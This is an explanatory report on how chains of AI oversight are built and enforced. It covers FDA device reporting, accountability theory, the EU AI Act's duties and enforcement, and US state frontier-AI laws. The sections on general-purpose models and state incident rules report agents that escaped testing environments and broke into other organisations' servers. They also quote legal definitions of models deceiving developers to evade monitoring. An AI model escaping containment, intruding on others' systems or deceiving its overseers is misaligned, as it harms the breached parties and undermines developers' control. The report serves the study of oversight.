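# Chains of accountability for AI oversight: designs, and the evidence on what makes them bind

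## What a chain of oversight is and when it binds

A chain of oversight is a series of actors, each of which must answer to the next, either for an AI system or for how well it oversaw another actor. A developer might report its test results to an auditor, the auditor might report its findings to a public authority, and the authority might answer to a minister or a legislature. Chains exist because a single overseer seldom has the staff, access and technical knowledge to do the whole job. They are much older than AI and are also used to oversee company accounts, food imports and medical devices.

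Suppose a US hospital uses a diagnostic system to read brain scans. A device manufacturer sells the system, which it built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another firm trained. The system misses a bleed and the patient dies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such systems as medical devices, and its *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists who must report such a death and to whom.

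| Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death that the device may have caused | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days after learning of it |
| Hospital | Serious injury | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Malfunction without harm | Nobody, though it may tell FDA | No deadline |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
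| Manufacturer | Event that needs a remedy to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 work days |
| Developer of the underlying model | No duty under these rules | | |

The hospital has to report only errors that cause harm, so if a radiologist catches the missed bleed in time, it may report the error but need not. The manufacturer does have to report a dangerous malfunction, but its deadline starts running only when it learns of one, and the people best placed to tell it have no duty to do so.

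The last row of the table is the newer problem, which FDA took up in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA holds that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, while developers of foundation models could choose to file information about their models. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the manufacturer may otherwise have little access to that information. The trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the developer can also initiate changes to the model, so the manufacturer could be accountable for a device whose behaviour has shifted because of an update it did not make. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*,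 a 2026 briefing for the US Congress, found no sign that FDA had yet authorised a generative AI device, although hundreds of devices with other kinds of AI are on the market.

### Accountability and the three duties

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave the definition that best fits such cases in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

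Scholars dispute whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens argues that it does, because an actor who faces no possible sanction is engaged only in the "non-committal provision of information". The forum does not have to impose a sanction every time, and it can rely on another body to do so. An audit office, for example, usually cannot order anyone to stop the waste it exposes, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the head of the agency. Transparency alone is not enough, because a company that publishes a safety report for the general public is not answering to any particular forum.

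Bovens also describes how these relationships form a chain, with each relationship as a link. Voters delegate power to a parliament, parliament delegates to ministers, and ministers delegate to civil servants. Accounts are given in the opposite direction, so parliament and ministers are each both a forum and an actor.

By this test, the hospital's report to the manufacturer is not a link, because the manufacturer cannot judge the hospital or penalise it for failing to report. FDA's regulation requires the report, so if the hospital answers to anyone for not sending it, it answers to FDA. The manufacturer and FDA do form a link. Whether another link runs from the model's developer to the manufacturer depends on the contract between them. Covington reports that FDA has asked whether contracts could help manufacturers detect and respond to model updates.

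A working link involves up to three duties. A reporting duty requires one actor to pass specified information to another, usually by a deadline. A review duty requires the recipient to examine that information and reach a finding. A follow-up duty requires someone to act on the finding or check that someone else has. These duties correspond to Bovens's stages of informing, judging and facing consequences, except that follow-up includes repair as well as punishment.

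Reporting without the other two does not settle much. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on the market for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, added AI in 2021. Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. Faulty software, wider use of the device or a greater readiness to report could explain the increase, and it takes a review to tell these explanations apart.

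Follow-up is the duty that designers of oversight most easily leave vague. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, drew up an "AI Accountability Chain" that began with information and evaluation and ended with responsibility and consequences. NTIA's *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) acknowledges that the agency concentrated on the first part and that many commenters wanted clarity about the second. It only briefly discusses liability, regulatory enforcement, and a market that rewards trustworthy systems as possible sources of consequences. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) goes further and proposes an unbroken trail of evidence from the original requirements, through test results, approvals and operating logs, to the handling of incidents and the resulting changes in policy. It rates auditability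 as low if tests reveal worse results for one group and no record exists of a cause or a correction, even if the performance figures are complete.

### Intermediaries, and who pays them

Bodies that are neither the regulator nor the company do much of the reviewing. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) models their role. In textbook regulation, a regulator (R) makes rules that a target (T) has to follow. The model adds an intermediary (I), such as an auditor or certifier, which works with the regulator to influence what the target does, so that R → T becomes R → I → T. Regulators bring in intermediaries when they themselves lack people in the field, specialised expertise, independence, or legitimacy with those they regulate.

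The model can be extended by adding a second intermediary, such as an accreditation body that checks whether auditors are competent (R → I → I → T). For imported food, the FDA relies on independent bodies to accredit the private auditors who supplement its own inspectors. Somebody may then have to check the accreditation body, and Abbott and colleagues concede that this regress has no natural end. Formal models can help determine whether an added layer catches more faults than it lets through.

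An intermediary also creates new routes to capture, the domination of one party in the system by another. Capture usually refers to a company dominating its regulator, but with three parties the company can capture the auditor instead, which may be easier. The usual worry is the auditee-pays arrangement, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that reports serious faults risks losing the client, and a company that expects a bad report can look for a more lenient firm. Abbott and colleagues list some partial remedies, including the auditor's concern for its reputation, compulsory rotation and accreditation. They also cite the 2012 fire at a Karachi factory that accredited private auditors had recently certified. Accreditation is therefore no guarantee, though a single case is not enough to establish that the fee was to blame.

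Having the regulator pay the auditor has its own drawback, since whoever pays gains influence over the auditor. A companion article, *Enriching the RIT Framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017), emphasizes how intermediaries are selected and by whom. A reform could change either payment or selection without changing the other.

### Many hands, oversight and control

Even a well-placed forum may not know whom to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot work out who did what. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its most senior official, any member it picks, or each person for their own share. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation, which spares them from having to reconstruct what happened inside it.

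That shortcut works less well with AI, because the people involved work for different organisations. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* notes that when a hospital uses a closed model over the internet, the developer, the hospital and the clinician each control different parts of the system. It recommends that every deployment name an accountable clinician and institution, and log the model version and output behind each decision. The log matters as much as the names, because without it nobody can later establish whether the model had changed.

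Naming a person as responsible can also misplace blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a human reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent, including proposals to freeze customers' accounts. It calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", Elish's (2019) term for someone who absorbs the blame for a failure without the authority or information to prevent it. Under data protection law, the organisation in charge of the data remains legally responsible, whatever the reviewer signs.

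Laws and company policies would describe this reviewer as human oversight, a term that Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, find muddled. They separate oversight from control. Control operates before or during the system's use and aims to prevent failures, for instance through programmed limits or a person who can stop an action. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of policy and management, and works by detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only when it connects to control: testers who find a dangerous flaw before release achieve little if nobody can hold the release back. (Bovens draws the line elsewhere and counts accountability as one form of control. The sense that Manheim and Homewood give the word is the more useful one for AI systems.)

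In the hospital case, the model's developer controls the updates, but the manufacturer answers to FDA for their effects. A chain of oversight can therefore be formally complete and still leave out the only actor able to fix the fault.

Oversight depends on detection, and for want of better measures Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple one: coverage × detection × remediation. If faults are spread evenly across systems, a scheme that covers 80% of systems, finds half the faults in them and gets half of those repaired will fix 20% of all faults, even though none of the three rates looks disastrous by itself.

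### When an obligation binds

A binding obligation is a duty that an outside body can enforce by law. In practice that takes five things: a named duty-holder, a duty that someone can test, a deadline, a body with the power to act, and a sanction. The hospital's duty to report a death largely meets the first four. The rules specify the hospital, the event, the recipients and a clear limit of ten work days, and a federal agency can act on violations. Once somebody knows that the death occurred, checking compliance can be as simple as comparing two dates.

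Many duties specific to AI are much harder to test. In *MARLA*, a study of how to put the EU AI Act into practice, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) observe that there is no agreed threshold for compliance on bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability in a given context. An engineer asked to assess robustness will produce a benchmark score, while a lawyer reading the same article thinks about obligations and the state of the art. A duty to be "robust" can therefore be fully binding in law even though a breach is very difficult to prove. Review duties are prone to the same weakness, because an auditor who skims a report has arguably examined it.

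Whether a chain binds also depends a good deal on when its rules take effect and what powers its overseers have. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products begin to apply. No authority can enforce them before then. Sanctions also require more than a provision in a statute. Olsen (2015), quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, included "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning" in the meaning of accountability, which implies staff, budgets and a willingness to use the power.

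A voluntary pledge may contain the same promise as a binding rule, but the company that made it can usually withdraw it, unless contract or consumer law covers the broken promise. The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, covers some of the same ground as the AI Act, but as Buscemi and colleagues note, it is guidance that organisations may ignore. The filings that FDA has suggested for model developers would also be voluntary, so a developer that declined to file would break no rule. Pledges still have some value. Bovens accepts that an actor can take on an obligation by itself and that bad publicity is a real consequence. Contracts fall between pledges and law, because a manufacturer could sue a developer that failed to give notice of an update, but a regulator outside the contract generally could not.

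One chain can mix both kinds. For example, the law may require a company to report but not require anyone to read the reports. The company then complies in full by sending them, but the obligation ends at the second step.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Legal texts set out who owes what to whom, but they are not evidence that anyone obeys. Formal models show what overseers with given incentives would do and how errors build up over several links, but their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions. Experiments are the best source on cause and effect, because researchers change one feature of a chain, such as who pays the auditor, and compare the results. Most experiments on auditing come from outside AI, though, so applying them to AI requires an argument that the findings carry over. The long records of financial, factory and public audits have the same drawback.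 They cover real stakes over many years, but companies were not matched with auditors at random, so an auditor who seems lenient may just have had better clients.

Studies of AI supply chains can establish what each actor is able to see, which limits what it could report. Counts of how many companies complied with a rule come closest to showing whether it binds, but only if the researchers know how many companies the rule covered.

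Case reports trace a single failure from link to link in more detail than any other source. They are weak evidence of how often failures occur, because people investigate disasters but not uneventful years. Reports on medical AI have the same limit. *From model failure to system harm* cites 266 reports on devices with machine learning, of which 16% described harm and 4% near misses, and warns that such figures can't be used to reliably estimate how often harm occurs. *General Framework Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* examined the FDA's database for about 950 devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety. Near misses are probably undercounted, partly because hospitals need not report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

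## The European Union's chain from provider to public authority

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats AI much as the EU already treats toys, lifts and medical devices. A company must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and public authorities police the market afterwards. Among the systems the Act permits, the requirements are strictest for those it classes as high-risk. These are either safety parts of regulated products (Annex I) or systems used in eight sensitive areas, such as education, credit and policing (Annex III). The Digital Omnibus amended parts of the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full text with the changes marked.

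The duties for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet observe whether the chain works as set out in the legal text.

Suppose a Canadian firm builds software that ranks job applications. A Dutch company imports it, a Belgian reseller distributes it, and a Belgian supermarket chain uses it to draw up shortlists. Recruitment is one of the high-risk areas listed in Annex III, under point 4. Article 6 lets a provider argue that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But such a system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal data is profiling.

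### From the developer to the employer

The Canadian firm is the provider and has most of the duties. It must manage risks, control the quality of its training data, and design the tool so that it logs its own operation and a person can oversee it (Articles 9 to 15). It also needs a quality management system and technical documentation that would let an authority judge compliance. Before the sale, it must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool complies, affix the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it must collect and analyse data on how the tool performs in use (Article 72).

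Providers of hiring tools carry out their own conformity assessment, as do providers of tools for scoring borrowers, marking exams and assessing asylum claims. Systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow a procedure called internal control, which, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The provider checks its own quality system and documentation and decides whether they comply. Only biometric systems, under point 1, may need a notified body. Their providers can choose between a notified body and self-assessment if they have fully applied the official technical standards. If they have not applied the standards, or cannot because none exist, they must use a notified body.

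A firm that assesses its own hiring tool is still answerable, and must keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it. But nobody outside the firm has to read it before the tool starts ranking people. The Commission could extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments.

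The importer and the distributor must check the tool's paperwork but need not test the tool itself. The importer confirms that the provider carried out the assessment, drew up the documentation and appointed a representative in the EU (Article 23). The distributor checks for the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions (Article 24). Each must hold the tool back if it has reason to think the tool does not comply. A reseller that puts its own name on the tool becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties (Article 25). If the Canadian firm built the tool on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. The amending law made breaches of this duty finable, according to Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

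The supermarket chain is the deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It also has to tell applicants that it uses the tool. As a private employer, it doesn't have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of public bodies, banks that score borrowers and some other deployers.

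| Actor | Main duties | Time limits | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Assess and document the system, monitor it after sale, correct faults (Articles 9–20, 43, 72) | Assessment before sale; documents kept 10 years; correction "immediately" | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Importer and distributor | Check that the required papers exist (23, 24) | Before supplying the system | Market surveillance authority |
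| Deployer | Oversee use, keep logs, report risks and incidents (26) | Logs kept at least 6 months; serious incidents "immediately" | Market surveillance authority, in most cases |
| Notified body | Assess some biometric systems and regulated products (31–34, 43) | Certificates last at most 4 years (Annex III) or 5 (Annex I) | Notifying authority |
| Notifying authority | Designate and monitor notified bodies (28–30, 36) | No fixed interval for checks | Its member state; the Commission can intervene over a notified body |
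| Market surveillance authority | Evaluate systems, order correction, ban or recall (73, 79) | Measures within 7 days of an incident report | Its member state; the Commission in disputes |
| Commission, through its AI Office | Settle disputes, supervise some systems and all general-purpose models (75, 81, 88) | 6 months for most disputes | Court of Justice of the EU |

### Notified bodies and the people who write the standards

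For a face-recognition system or a medical device that contains AI, the chain can include two more actors, a notified body and a notifying authority. The notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance (European Commission, *Annex VII*). Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies (Future of Life Institute, *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic*, 2024). If a notified body no longer meets the requirements, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. If the state fails to act, the Commission can take these steps itself (Article 37).

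Critics object that the provider pays its own auditor and may choose any notified body, and that notified bodies for medical devices have certified dangerous products. Defenders point to Article 31, which requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and bars it from helping to design such systems or selling advice that could compromise its judgement. These rules remove several conflicts of interest, but the provider still pays the notified body.

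The Digital Omnibus goes a little further for systems that the AI Office supervises. When such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task at once if it performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly, so the EU has changed only who selects it. The change affects few companies, because it excludes AI in regulated products and most Annex III systems need no outside assessment. It mainly covers biometric systems that come from companies that also develop the underlying model, or that are on the largest online platforms.

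The other complaint is that regulated companies have too much influence over technical standards. A duty to be "accurate" becomes testable once a standard specifies what it requires, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply (Article 40). Expert committees write these standards at CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards and electrotechnical bodies. Critics say that companies can afford to send far more experts than trade unions or civil society groups. People who work for the regulated firms may then settle political questions, such as how much difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable.

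Defenders reply that the standards are voluntary, that the Act calls for a balanced representation of interests, and that only people who build such systems know what a test can measure. They add that the Commission decides whether to recognise a standard, can recognise it with restrictions, and can write common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. That last power is the strongest answer, if the Commission has staff who can spot a weak technical threshold. For the hiring tool, the dispute over standards matters more than the one over notified bodies, because no notified body will review the tool and a standard may be the only outside benchmark the provider uses.

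### When the tool goes wrong

The tool might systematically mark down women who have taken career breaks. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Sex discrimination falls into the last category. If the supermarket chain identifies such an incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

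The provider's own deadline depends on the harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it must report as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within:

- 15 days for most serious incidents, including discrimination;
- 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

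These limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the cause.

The reporting deadline suits a death better than a biased ranking, because a death has a date, while each rejected applicant sees only one rejection. The provider and the employer become aware of the pattern only if one of them compares outcomes across groups, so a firm that looks less closely may also have less to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. The Act had required guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published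 this draft in September.

The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take "appropriate measures", and the Act leaves it to decide what is appropriate. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted, and inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Applicants can also complain directly to the authority (Article 85), which gives it information that does not depend on the companies.

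Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, without waiting for an order. The provider must also warn the distributor and, where applicable, the importer and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authority.

If the provider does not act, Article 79 takes over:

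1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that the tool presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act.
2. If it finds that the tool does not comply, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period. As the European Commission's *Article 79* page shows, this period cannot exceed 15 working days, and product law may make it shorter.
3. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the tool on its national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
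4. The others have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

Under Article 81, the Commission settles disagreements between national authorities. If Belgium bans the tool and the French authority objects, perhaps because it reads the evidence of bias differently, the Commission consults the Belgian authority and the company. It then has six months from Belgium's notification (60 days for a prohibited practice) to decide whether the ban is justified. If it upholds the ban, every member state must act against the tool; otherwise Belgium must lift the ban. The procedure prevents a faulty product from staying on the market indefinitely in one lenient country. But it begins only after an authority has taken a measure. The company has 15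 working days to correct a fault once the authority confirms it, but Article 79 sets no deadline for the authority's evaluation, which may take a year.

Under Article 99, providers, importers, distributors, deployers and notified bodies that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for misleading an authority or a notified body is €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller companies, the lower of the two figures applies. Article 99(4) does not list Article 73, which covers incident reporting, among its offences. A provider that reports an incident late may therefore face only whatever penalty its member state has chosen to set, unless the delay also reveals a breach of another duty, such as the duty to maintain reporting procedures.

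### Later dates and a second supervisor

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started to apply. It moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing the incident-reporting article, but that article covers only providers of high-risk systems. Because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the article binds no provider until those rules apply.

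Systems already on the market get a larger concession. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the chain for as long as its maker leaves the design largely alone. (For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.)

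The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, exclusive authority to supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and courts, as well as AI used by police, border authorities and banks.

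National authorities would still supervise the Canadian firm in the example, because it used another company's model. If the model's developer sold a hiring tool of its own, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and the Belgian authority would still supervise the supermarket. The developer would report incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its representative is based. If that country is Ireland, the Belgian authority has to rely on the supermarket's report. A national authority that suspects the developer can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

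The AI Office gains the power to inspect premises, order access to these systems, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and make commitments offered by a company legally binding. The amended Article 77 is less helpful to the victims of a biased tool. Equality bodies and similar authorities must now request a company's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which adds a step before the people best qualified to recognise discrimination can see the evidence.

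Oversight of hiring tools still depends on national authorities, and many states were slow to set them up. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a review of EU enforcement published in August 2026 by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing on the delay. Only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, according to the briefing, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. Some states may have named an authority without notifying the Commission, and others may have caught up since March, so the figure is only a rough guide to readiness.

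### General-purpose models

The chain for developers of general-purpose models is shorter and already in operation. It runs directly from the developer to the AI Office, with no notified body or national authority in between. Article 53 requires the developer to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developer must also inform the companies that build on its model, a duty that FDA's reporting rules do not place on the model developer in the hospital example. The AI Office receives the technical documentation only on request.

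Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, secure them against theft and tampering, reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The reports are due "without undue delay" rather than within a set number of days, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

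A code of practice fills in some of the detail, such as a five-day limit for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying duties and show compliance in some other way.

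The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could only engage with developers informally until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four of these powers: to demand information (Article 91), to evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), to order a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93), and to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Developers can also be fined for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Staffing also limits enforcement, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before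 the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office began with the mildest of its powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and says they included extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received one, mostly firms that were not yet in informal contact with the office. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, so it can now learn of problems from people other than the developer.

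In October the Commission disclosed requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. This is the clearest sign so far that officials are carrying out a review duty, because they read what the companies sent and asked for more. The Commission has also said that it could recall a model in an extreme case. By early December, however, the only reported uses of the new powers were requests for information, not fines or orders.

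One legal doubt that could weaken this chain is whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about models that escape from a testing environment. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and a company could argue that the break-ins arose from such testing. But the same paragraph does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that enters another company's servers is arguably operating outside the laboratory.

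It is also unclear what a developer has to report. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a software repository. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did file a report about agents that took over a German-language website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The definition of a serious incident lists deaths, damaged infrastructure, violated rights and serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion that the victim stops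 early may cause none of these, even though it reveals as much about the model as a successful one.

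## Chains around frontier developers: state laws, voluntary accords and licensed auditors

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, are subject to a few state laws and their own voluntary commitments. Two research proposals would add private reviewers, one by building up a profession of AI auditors and the other by licensing private firms to act as regulators.

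### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California first tried in 2024 with SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53, the law it later passed, and which the governor vetoed. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) treats SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, as the successor to SB 1047. Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes an emerging common state model.

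California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model. A "large" frontier developer, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without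 meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue above which a developer must publish a framework | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
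| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

The New York figures are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also reports that the state has opened registration for large developers.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten topics but leaves the content to the company. The company must then comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. Because the law doesn't set a required level of safety for models, the company chooses its own threshold for compliance. This avoids the problem that Buscemi and colleagues found in the AI Act, where nobody has agreed on a threshold. It also rewards cautious drafting, since a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can breach.

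The incident reports have a similar weakness. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

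Several agents escaped from tests in 2026 and broke into other companies' servers. If such a break-in hurts nobody and does well under $1 billion in damage, the developer probably has to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes. Illinois uses the same four definitions, so its shorter deadline should bring in the same reports sooner. The Illinois deadline is also harder to delay, because it begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whereas California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers one. Both states require developers to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

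California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review the reports that developers send, and allows it to review reports from the public. But the law sets no deadline for the review and gives the office no power to order a correction. The office may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 it must produce an annual summary without company names. Citizens cannot obtain the reports through a public records request.

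Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, whereas the AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is at least 3% of revenue. Fines for several violations could add up. But they apply only to large developers, so a smaller firm with a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it fails to.

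Whistleblowers give the attorney general a second source of information. SB 53 bars developers from stopping employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, and from punishing them for doing so. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Engineers outside the safety team have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, though they may well be the first to notice that a safeguard is off.

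### The Illinois audits

Illinois adds a reviewer from outside both the company and the state. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met the framework requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The lead auditor signs a report on any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and possible conflicts of interest.

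In Illinois, the auditor sees more than the state does. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, although it may impose security and confidentiality protocols. The developer sends the emergency management agency and the attorney general a redacted report and keeps the full one on file. The passage it redacts on security grounds could be the one that would justify a lawsuit. California's vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required annual audits, would have let the attorney general obtain the full report on request, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. A bill in the New York State Senate would likewise let officials inspect an unredacted report by a "third party verifier".

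Large developers in Illinois must also file a disclosure statement each year and pay a share of the agency's administrative costs. Olsen argues that accountability requires building the capacity to sanction, and these fees help by giving the agency some money for staff, which a reporting duty alone would not.

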